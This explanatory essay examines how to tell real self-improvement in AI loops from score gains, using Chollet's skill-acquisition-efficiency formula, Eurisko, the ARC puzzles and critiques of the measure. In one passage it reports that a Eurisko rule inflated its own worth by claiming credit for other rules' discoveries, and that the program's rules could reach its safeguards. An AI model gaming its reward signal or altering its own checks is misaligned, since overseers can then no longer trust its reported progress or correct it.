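# Skill-acquisition efficiency as a test of genuine self-improvement in AI

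## What a self-improving loop is, and how its gains can mislead

A self-improving loop is a process in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its successor, tests them and keeps some. The idea dates back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design machines more capable than themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes self-improving systems as moving from research prototypes into everyday use.

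People who build self-improving loops usually cite a rising test score as evidence that the loops work. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a rising score is weak evidence by itself, because a system can also score higher by preparing more for the same test. The dispute is therefore about what counts as improvement.

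### The parts of a loop

Most loops today run on language models, which are programs that continue a text one small piece, or token, at a time. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little over a large amount of text until the model's predictions improve. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps add to its test-time compute, which is the computation a system uses while solving a task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

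A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which feeds it prompts, stores its notes and runs its tools, is called the harness (Ren and colleagues prefer the word scaffold). Better scores can come from the harness alone. The company Poetiq wrote one that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, and Chollet and colleagues verified that it raised the model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%. The model's weights did not change, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

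Suppose an agent repairs faulty software and is tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark has 100 faults, and the agent repairs 40. A round of the loop begins when a program, perhaps the agent itself, reads the 60 failures and finds that the agent often submits a repair without running it. The program proposes adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to run the code first. The changed agent then attempts all 100 faults. If it repairs 44, the loop keeps the line and the next round starts from the new version. If it repairs 38, the loop drops the line and tries something else. A few hundred rounds can raise the score a long way. A loop can also change other parts of the system. Ren and colleagues divide loops into those that alter the model's weights, which is slower but gives gains that last and spread over many tasks, and those that alter the harness,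 which is quicker and easy to undo.

The improver is the part of the loop that proposes and makes changes. The distinction between the improver and the system that does the tasks matters even when one program fills both roles, because either can improve without the other. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 played better as it gained experience, but its method of learning stayed as Samuel had written it. Ren and colleagues therefore class it as a learning system rather than a self-improving one. A benchmark score measures the system that does the tasks. Finding out whether the improver has got better requires a swap test, in which the old and new improvers run from the same starting system with the same budget and researchers compare what they produce.

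A self-improving loop can also appear to make gains that are due to chance. Suppose the improver offers 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task whichever change it carries. On 100 tasks, luck alone typically moves the score by about five points either way, and the luckiest of the 100 versions will score around 52%. A loop that keeps the top scorer will then show a gain of about twelve points, although the agent is no better. Scoring the winner again on held-out tasks, which nobody used to choose changes during development, corrects the error, and the score falls back to about 40%. But held-out tasks can be new to the system and still be of a kind that its developers spent months preparing it for. Unfamiliar tasks, which neither the system nor its developers prepared for, are much harder to find.

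### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s, already showed both halves of the problem, the improver and the score. It grew out of his doctoral project, AM (for Automated Mathematician), which started from 115 concepts in set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. AM combined and altered the concepts and arrived at the natural numbers, then multiplication, then the primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce junk, such as the concept of numbers that are both odd and even. The share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as George Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, and Lenat's explanation for the decline was that those heuristics suited sets, while AM had moved on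 to number theory.

In Eurisko, Lenat stored rules in the same form as concepts, as entries with labelled slots, so the program could work on both. Each entry had a worth of up to 1000, which rose or fell with its record. Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO* (1983). Rule H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule recommended trying to generalise anything with that kind of record. Eurisko therefore copied H12 and changed an AND in the copy's condition to an OR. It considered the copy much more often than the original but found it useful no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, any one of which would have prevented the mistake. Two of them lasted, including one that banned replacing AND with OR in a rule's condition. Eurisko was applying the same loop of proposing, testing and dropping to the rules it used to make improvements.

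Eurisko's most famous result came from a war game called Traveller. Players in its national tournament designed fleets of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, making about fifty choices for each ship. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and left the program to fight simulated battles overnight, about 10,000 by Johnson's count. Eurisko began with a fleet of twenty large ships with huge guns, close to what most human entrants brought. It finished with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, carrying many small weapons. That fleet won the 1981 tournament, and most opponents resigned within minutes.

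The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different fleet, fast and without armour, won in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules had come out only about a week beforehand, which would have been too little time for the program to settle on a winning design in the first year. Some of what it had worked out in 1981 still applied, in particular a rule that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. This part of the story comes closest to showing faster learning, since the task had changed and the program had less time. But the evidence is Lenat's recollection of two unmatched runs, and he also knew the game better by the second.

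It is hard to say how much of the credit belonged to the program. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed the rules he thought bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Many of the winning ideas were loopholes in the rulebook. For example, one kind of hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 crew on ships that needed 99, and the first such hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough. Ren and colleagues repeat computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that the program depended on its user as an outside judge and had no reliable way of its own to tell which changes had helped.

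In Lenat's program Eurisko, a newly written rule once climbed to a worth of 999. Lenat was delighted, but when he looked at what the rule did, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule came up with a highly valued conjecture. Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguards, so Lenat eventually had to set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not alter. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its own operation, but by his account every attempt ended in bugs.

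Eurisko's results outside Traveller were uneven. In chip design, it produced some usable design rules and a compact three-dimensional device that performed two logical operations at once. In set theory and number theory, it ran for about 500 hours and found 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting, but no powerful new rules specific to those fields.

Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that notation explained why small edits worked on AM's concepts but not on heuristics. AM wrote each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language with deep roots in mathematics, and a small edit to such a program tends to produce another sensible piece of mathematics. Replacing the test for "set" with the test for "list", for example, turns the definition of a set of sets into the definition of a list of lists. Heuristics don't fit Lisp as naturally. They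 took a page or more of code, and the same small edits nearly always left them useless or worse. Lenat got valid new heuristics only after he had spent years breaking the old ones into dozens of short, specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. A good part of Eurisko's ability to improve itself therefore came from a notation that a person had largely designed.

Eurisko eventually stopped producing useful new rules as well. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that starting with too little knowledge "ultimately doomed AM and Eurisko". They compared the programs to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a larger fire. Lenat spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Whether or not his diagnosis was right, nobody could have told from a list of Eurisko's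 victories that it was about to run out of useful new rules.

### The ARC puzzles

Lenat prepared Eurisko for Traveller concept by concept. Chollet wanted tests that would make that sort of preparation impossible, and in 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A grid can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. A hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one. The solver then gets a new left grid and has two attempts to draw the matching right grid, cell by cell.

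In an invented example, the left grid of the first pair shows three blue shapes on a black ground, and the right grid is identical except that the biggest shape is red. Several rules fit this pair, because the biggest shape is also the tallest and the furthest left. In the second pair the red shape is on the right, and in the third it is short and wide, next to a tall, thin shape with fewer cells. Only "paint the shape with the most cells red" fits all three pairs. The test grid has five yellow shapes, and a solver who has found the rule needs perhaps ten seconds to apply it.

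Each puzzle has a different rule, so a rule learned on one should be of no direct use on another. Solving the puzzles takes no language or facts about the world. Chollet and colleagues assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before they are four. It includes the idea of an object, simple notions of shape and connection, and counting. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested each puzzle on two to ten members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them could solve.

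ARC-AGI-2 has two sets of 120 puzzles for official scores, and neither is public. One is fully private and decides the annual competition. The organisers use the other to test commercial models, and they accept that some puzzles may leak because they have to be sent to the companies' servers. The individual puzzles are held out, but the format has been public since 2019, so anyone can train a system on thousands of home-made puzzles of the same type.

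### Two loops, one score

Suppose two laboratories each run a self-improving loop for a month on a benchmark of such puzzles. Both systems improve from 40% to 75% on held-out puzzles, with the same spending per puzzle. In the first laboratory, the improver spends the month writing practice puzzles that resemble the ones the system had failed and training the system on them. In the second, the improver changes how the system forms guesses about a rule and how it discards them when an example does not fit.

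Then somebody gives both systems an unfamiliar task, such as working out the rules of an invented card game by watching hands being played. Before the month began, either system would have needed to watch 60 hands to play correctly. The first still needs 60, while the second needs 20.

The benchmark does not distinguish these loops. The first laboratory has not cheated, and its gain would be as good as the other's if its customers were paying for solved grid puzzles. But its system has gained skill without learning any faster. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, writes in *ARC-AGI Series* that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" skill for a system, which hides how well the system generalises on its own. The two laboratories differ in their count of hands, 60 against 20, which a score alone does not show.

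## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

The claim that developers can "buy" skill comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles. The paper criticized AI researchers for mostly judging a system by its skill at one task, such as a board game or a video game. This works fairly well for people, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using some general ability that would also help with other things. A machine can become strong at chess without any such ability.

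In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a chess program would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because human players use all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it was of much use beyond similar board games. Chollet concludes that the intelligence belonged to the engineers, whose thinking produced Deep Blue just as a mathematician's thinking produces a written proof.

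Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. Chollet's example is a program that stores situations in a table, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. Its developers can generate as much play of a video game as they like, so they can fill the table until the program plays at any level they want. But the program gets no better at handling situations unlike those in the table, because its rule for judging similarity has not changed.

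OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 generalised much as the table did. He allowed that later ones might do better, but said that researchers would have to show this by measuring generalisation, because beating human players could not show it.

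### Levels of generalisation

Chollet uses "generalisation" for the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes two kinds by whose earlier situations count. System-centric generalisation counts only situations the system itself has encountered. Developer-aware generalisation also counts those its developers have encountered, treating the developers as part of the system. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and then writes fixed rules for sorting them. The program has not learned from any photographs, so all of them are new by the system-centric standard, but the developer-aware standard requires it to sort photographs from outside the 1,000.

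He also ranks generalisation by how far it reaches. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise, because it has already covered every situation it could face. A classifier that learns from thousands of pictures of cats and dogs and then labels new ones shows local generalisation. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. One test is whether a robot can make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other animals. He judged that even the most advanced AI systems of 2019 had not reached the broad level.

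This ranking explains why he was unimpressed by some tests that look demanding. New levels of a familiar game require only local generalisation. A benchmark of many different tasks doesn't test broader generalisation either if the tasks are public, because developers can prepare for each one.

### The quantities in the formula

Chollet models learning as an exchange between a task and what he calls an intelligent system. The task supplies situations, such as chess positions, scores the responses and returns some feedback. The intelligent system produces a skill program that responds to the situations, and revises it as feedback arrives. When training ends, the last skill program is evaluated without the system that made it. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet defines skill as the program's average score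 in evaluation and attributes intelligence to the process that produced the program.

To quantify knowledge, Chollet borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He writes this length as H(s). A string of a trillion zeros has a small H, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string of random digits has an H close to its own length. He also uses H(a | b), the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. If b contains most of a, H(a | b) is small.

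All three of his quantities refer to the same string, Sol, which is the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill in evaluation. A system's priors, P, are the share of Sol that it already contains before training begins. IS₀ stands for the system in that initial state:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Knowledge unrelated to a task barely counts toward a system's priors for that task. For example, adding an encyclopedia to a system leaves its priors for chess almost unchanged.

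Experience, E, adds up the relevant information that is new to the system at each step t of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

Here data_t stands for the situation, response and feedback at that step. Noise and repeats of what the system has already absorbed add nothing to the sum. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, only those 10 count toward its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them all.

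Generalisation difficulty, GD, depends on a further program, TrainSol, which is the shortest one that does perfectly on the training situations. GD is the share of Sol that remains to be found by somebody who has both TrainSol and the initial system:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet's equation defines generalization difficulty (GD) as the share of the evaluation solution's complexity that the training solution leaves unexplained, although his prose at one point describes it as the share explained. If the training solution is already good enough for the evaluation, GD is zero.

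Chollet illustrates the difference with three points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false", and the points at 0.15 and −0.1 are labeled "true". A very short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits the first two points but fails on −0.1. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, because it is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The shortest rule that fits the training points leaves out information that would have been useful for the new one.

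### The formula and a worked example

The complete formula for the intelligence of a system over a scope, or set of tasks, is:

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- IS is the system, T is a task in the scope, and Avg takes the average over all the tasks.
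- θ_T is the skill threshold, the score at which the task counts as solved.
- ω_T is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving the task. It also brings scores from different tasks to a common scale.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one particular sequence of situations, responses and feedback. Cur_T contains only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold.
- P_C is the probability of curriculum C, and has nothing to do with priors.
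- GD, P and E are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience for that system on that task. GD and E also depend on the curriculum.

A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill that the system can reach on each task.

Suppose two companies each build a program to play a new board game. The shortest program that wins 80% of its games against a standard opponent is 1,000 bits long. Company A gives its program a little general knowledge about board games, while Company B's engineers study the game and write most of a winning strategy into theirs. After the same practice games, both programs win 80% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, let the value of the task times the threshold equal 1, and let each program have a single curriculum, with probability 1.

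| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution held before practice | 100 | 800 |
| Relevant new bits taken in during practice | 1,100 | 400 |
| Bits still missing, given the training solution and the initial program | 600 | 120 |
| Priors, P | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Experience, E | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Value, GD ÷ (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two programs have the same skill, but A's value is five times B's. A test that counted only practice would put B first, since B took in 400 bits and A took in 1,100. But a bit from an engineer counts as much as a bit from practice, so B's priors offset that advantage, and P + E comes to 1.2 for both programs. The whole gap therefore comes from GD, which cannot exceed about 1 − P because it counts only the part of the solution the program lacks. Priors of 0.8 limit B's GD to about 0.2. If B had started with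 the complete solution, its GD and its value would both have been zero, even though it would have won 80% of its games from the first day.

A also wastes some of its practice. It needs 900 more bits but takes in 1,100, because it fails to absorb some of them the first time and has to see them again. Without that waste, its experience would be 0.9 and its value 0.6. Reliability also affects the value. If A reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, the probabilities of its successful curricula would add up to 0.5, and its value would fall to 0.25.

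### Core knowledge

Nobody can fill in a table like this for a real system, and Chollet accepts that a full measurement of prior knowledge is impractical. He instead recommends choosing tasks that all the systems can learn, fixing one level of skill, making sure the systems start with similar priors, and comparing how much experience each needs to reach that level.

For a comparison between machines and people, this means settling what people start with. Chollet sets aside reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, because they serve a particular body. He also sets aside inborn assumptions about how to learn, because he regards these as part of the intelligence that the test should measure. That leaves inborn knowledge about the world, which is the core knowledge that the ARC puzzles assume. The theory behind it describes four systems:

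- Objects hold together, keep existing, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet kept to these systems in the hope that neither a person's schooling nor a machine's training data would help much. He conceded that psychologists had not settled the list and that the puzzles might not capture it well. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who allow for a possible fifth system that represents social partners.

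Chollet deliberately takes humans as the reference. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet therefore sees no sense in building or measuring intelligence without first choosing a set of tasks, and he thinks human tasks are the only ones researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

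### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

This put him at odds with the best-known earlier formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would favour no species or culture. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

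$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π and its universal intelligence is Υ. E here is the set of environments, and μ is one of them. An environment receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, and the rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same measure that Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about one millionth at 20 bits.

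Deep Blue scores badly on this measure, as it does on Chollet's, because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. A crude agent that tracks which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats the best one, ranks above it. Learning quickly helps, because an agent that works out an environment early can collect more of the reward. But the formula has no term for what the agent knew at the start or how much data it used. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent earns its rewards by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. In the invented board game, program B would probably collect more reward than program A, because B starts close to a winning strategy.

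Someone who wants to know what an agent can accomplish has good reason to prefer Legg and Hutter's formula to Chollet's. But Legg and Hutter's formula is of little help in determining whether a system's success came from its own learning or from its developers' preparation.

Legg and Hutter's measure drops the human point of reference but still depends on a choice of tasks. Its weights depend on the length of the shortest program, which in turn depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference computer could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe,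 yet the score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. Both formulas involve a choice of scope, which is easier to see in Chollet's.

Chollet's own choice of scope may still be a poor one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in his tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, and notes that the people who run the benchmark also control the design of its tasks. This objection applies more to ARC than to the formula, which allows any scope. But researchers can only apply the formula through some test, so a narrow test is a serious problem in practice.

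José Hernández-Orallo, who had worked on general tests of intelligence since the 1990s and commented on a draft of Chollet's paper, takes a different approach to scope. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), he, Loe and colleagues call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, where difficulty reflects the resources a task demands. They measure how capable an agent is separately from how evenly its capability is spread, and illustrate the difference with two agents that both average 0.625. One reliably solves the easy items but does much worse on the harder ones. The other succeeds and fails at every level of difficulty, and gets everything wrong in one subject.

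Their distinction points to a gap in Chollet's formula, which takes a plain average over tasks. A system with a value of 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest gets the same result, 0.5, as a system with 0.5 on all of them. But their experiments measure what agents can already do, not how they learn, so the experiments cannot replace Chollet's measure of learning.

### Whether anyone can compute the formula

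No program can find the shortest program for every string, and Gurevich adds that none can even estimate its length to within a fixed error. He also objects that Chollet's ratios depend heavily on the programming language in which the lengths are measured. Specialists usually dismiss this worry because changing the language alters any length by at most a constant, but that constant can be large enough to change a ratio completely. In Gurevich's example, a task has a GD of 1/100. In a language where every length is a million bits greater, its GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

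The same change would nearly eliminate program A's fivefold lead in the board-game example. P and E come from differences between lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out, but GD comes from a length without subtracting another, so the bits remain. Program A's value would become about 833.8 and program B's about 833.4.

Nobody would choose such a language without a reason, and Gurevich agrees that researchers could, in principle, settle on one with as little built in as possible. Still, he finds the formal part of Chollet's paper unconvincing and notes that it proves no theorems. But although he doubts that learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence, he finds it hard to deny that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

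Chollet says that his formula is not the "one true" definition of intelligence, and he expects researchers to work with computable approximations. His own test, ARC, does not include such an approximation. In 2019 he acknowledged that he had no figure for the generalisation difficulty of the ARC puzzles, and hoped to estimate it from how often people solve them. He suggested a test closer to the formula, in which the solver could keep asking for new examples of a puzzle and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which counts a player's moves, takes up part of that idea. He also proposed training a system on one game and then measuring how much practice it needs to learn variants that its developers have never seen.

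Researchers can make task difficulty computable by working in a small artificial world. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds a family of tasks from combinations of rules, and sets their difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, the system does not see beforehand. This approach has a narrow scope, and the paper describes even its hardest level as only a small step towards what Chollet calls broad generalisation.

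The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked him about the definition. He accepted that Chollet had a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. An answer would have to show that learning efficiency measured by a test predicts success at other things. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet established this for ARC.

### Whether intelligence requires learning

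By Chollet's definition, a system that can already do everything asked of it but learns nothing has almost no intelligence. By contrast, *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a language model with fixed weights and no randomness as intelligent in a field if it answers every question in that field correctly, even though it cannot learn. The paper treats the speed of acquiring skill as a separate dimension.

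Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that the definition clashes with ordinary usage. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so under the definition human intelligence would decline with age. Chollet's formula makes the clash worse, because adults also have greater priors. The usual reply uses psychologists' distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. Chollet says that ARC is meant to test only fluid intelligence. Anyone who uses "intelligence" for both will find his definition too narrow.

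Chen also objects that learning does not proceed at a constant rate. One student may learn faster up to 90% mastery, and another may learn faster after that. The formula still gives an answer, because it measures how much experience each student needs to reach a fixed threshold, but the answer can change with the threshold, so a careful comparison would give results at several thresholds. Chen wrongly reads Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chollet describes unlimited data as one of the two ways in which developers "buy" skill.

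Most of this disagreement is about how to define "intelligence". People who call the fixed model intelligent can still ask whether its successor learns new tasks from less experience, and they would need a measure like Chollet's to find out.

### The missing cost of computing

In Chollet's formula, neither priors nor experience includes computation. Suppose two programs receive the same three examples of a puzzle, and one considers five possible rules while the other considers a billion. If they started with the same knowledge and both solve the puzzle, the formula gives them the same value. Similarly, Gemini 3 Deep Think reasons far longer about an ARC puzzle than Gemini 3 Pro, but this doesn't count as more experience because both models have the same examples to learn from.

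Chollet deliberately left computation out of his measure of efficiency, along with time, energy and the risk of learning by trial. He thought that efficiency with information was the most useful angle for AI research at the time, and says that anyone who cares about the other factors can add terms to the formula. Legg and Hutter go further and reject resource limits as part of any definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

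The rat example is a good argument about the meaning of "intelligence" but a weaker one about efficiency, which depends on the resources a system uses. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the two, defining acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning, measured in bits per joule. A system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero but keeps the intelligence it has built up. On this measure, the program that tries a billion rules would normally rank far below the one that tries five, although both learned the same thing from the same three examples.

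## Applying the definition to a loop that improves itself

Chollet's formula describes one learner, but a self-improving loop produces a sequence of systems, so the formula gives one value for each generation. For simplicity, Chollet assumed that a system returns to a blank state, with only its built-in priors, before every new task. He thought the definitions would be easy to extend to systems that keep learning across many tasks, but he did not write out the extension. A loop needs it because each generation starts from what the previous one left behind.

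### The cost of the next skill

Suppose a loop adds one skill to its system each month, and every skill takes 100 examples to learn. After ten months the system has learned ten skills from 1,000 examples, and its score on a benchmark of those ten tasks has risen every month. The eleventh skill will still take 100 examples. A second loop also adds one skill each month and needs 100 examples for the first, but it makes its system a better learner, so each later skill takes 20% fewer examples than the one before. Its ten skills take about 446 examples in total, and the eleventh will take about 11. Both loops have the same record on the benchmark, as with the two laboratories.

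A loop should be judged by how its system learns, on this argument, because a loop that only adds skills doesn't make the next skill any easier to acquire. The system is no better at improving in month ten than it was in month one. Recursive self-improvement usually means more than a series of gains. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes it as AI improving itself so that the improved version can improve "even more efficiently".

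### Inherited priors

This is hard to quantify because each generation starts with whatever the previous one learned. Under Chollet's definition, what was learned is experience for the parent but a prior for the child, and priors lower a system's value, as they did for program B in the board-game example.

Suppose the shortest solution to any new task is 1,000 bits long, and each example contains up to 25 new bits of it. The starting system absorbs only 10 bits per example, so it needs 100 examples per task. Three loops each begin with a copy of this system and run for a month.

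- The collector stores a finished skill for every task it practises and reuses none of them. On a new task it still needs 100 examples.
- The faster learner changes the procedure that draws information from examples. Its system now absorbs all 25 bits, so it needs 40 examples on any task.
- The library keeps the old procedure but breaks its finished skills into reusable pieces. On a task that resembles a stored skill, the pieces supply 600 of the 1,000 bits, and 40 examples supply the rest. On other tasks it needs 100 examples.

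Suppose half of the bits that a system lacks at the start are still missing after the shortest training solution, so the generalisation difficulty (GD) is (1 − P)/2. As before, experience includes the bits that a system had to see again, and the value of the task times the threshold equals 1.

| System and task | Examples | Priors, P | Experience, E | GD | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
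| Collector, any new task | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Faster learner, any new task | 40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Library, task like a stored skill | 40 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Library, other task | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The library now learns some tasks from 60% fewer examples, but its value under Chollet's formula has fallen on those same tasks. Chollet could defend the lower figure because the tasks are close to ones the system has already done. They therefore require less generalisation, and his formula is designed to give less credit for such tasks.

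The defence is weaker if the pieces are more general. Suppose they are ideas such as "object", "count" and "repeat until", and supply 600 bits of every task in the scope. The library then needs 40 examples per task, the same as the faster learner, but the formula scores it 0.13 and the faster learner 0.50. Chollet's distinction between knowledge about the world and assumptions about how to learn would separate the two gains, but he concedes in a footnote that it is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. His example is the brain's system for navigating flat space, which could be classed as either.

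In people, the line between knowledge and a way of learning hardly moves, because evolution changes it so slowly. A self-improving loop can move the same gain from one side to the other in an afternoon. It might save the note "change one thing at a time", then copy it into the system's prompt, then train the habit into the weights. Nobody can say at which step the knowledge became a way of learning.

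The result also depends on when the counting starts. If it starts at the beginning of the loop, the library's 600 bits count as experience. The old procedure absorbed 10 of every 25 bits offered, so earlier rounds had to offer about 1,500 bits to leave 600 in the library. The new task's 40 examples add about 1,000 bits, which brings E to 2.5, the same as for the starting system. The value is then at most 0.20, and the loop seems to have produced no improvement.

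The formula misses the benefit of reuse from either starting point. Learning the library's pieces took about 60 examples once, and reusing them saved 60 examples on each similar task that followed. Over ten such tasks, the system with the library uses 460 examples, against 1,000 for the starting system. The formula scores each task separately and averages the results, so it counts all the examples needed to learn the pieces again for every task. The saving appears only in the total number of examples across the whole run of tasks.

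If an engineer had written the pieces into the system before the loop began, the finished system would be identical, and its value counted from the present generation would still be 0.13. Only counting from the beginning of the loop distinguishes 600 bits that the loop gathered from 600 bits that its designers supplied. That difference matters for judging whether the loop works, though not for choosing between two finished systems. Chollet's developer-aware standard rules out tasks that the developers prepared for, and in a loop the improver is one of the developers. A task therefore does not count as unfamiliar if the improver wrote practice puzzles for it.

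Testing on unfamiliar tasks avoids most of this problem. If nothing that any generation inherits is relevant to a task, P is close to zero for all of them, so a tester can compare how many examples each generation needs. On an invented card game, the system with the library of specific pieces would need 100 examples, while the faster learner and the system with the library of general pieces would each need 40. It seems right to count the general library as a success, since its system learns things nobody prepared it for from fewer examples.

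Researchers can also take the inheritance away and see what remains. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of AI systems that control a body, did something close to this. Five of the seven skills needed no repair after the first draft. On the harder tasks, sessions that revised the previous version of a skill produced better versions than sessions that started over, in all 8 campaigns of one set and all 3 of another, on layouts that were new to every version. Most of this advantage remained when the sessions inherited only the previous version, and feedback gathered during development added a smaller amount on the task where the researchers measured it. This evidence suggests that the loop behaved more like the library than like the faster learner. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a matching control that keeps the improver but withholds the repair knowledge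 it gained in earlier rounds.

### Sunehag's work budgets

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind asks how well a system can do within stated limits, instead of using the ratio. He includes computation, which Chollet left out, and measures it as work, the number of operations the system carries out, under a rule fixed in advance about which operations count. The information allowance is the maximum length of any extra instructions or hints that come with the task.

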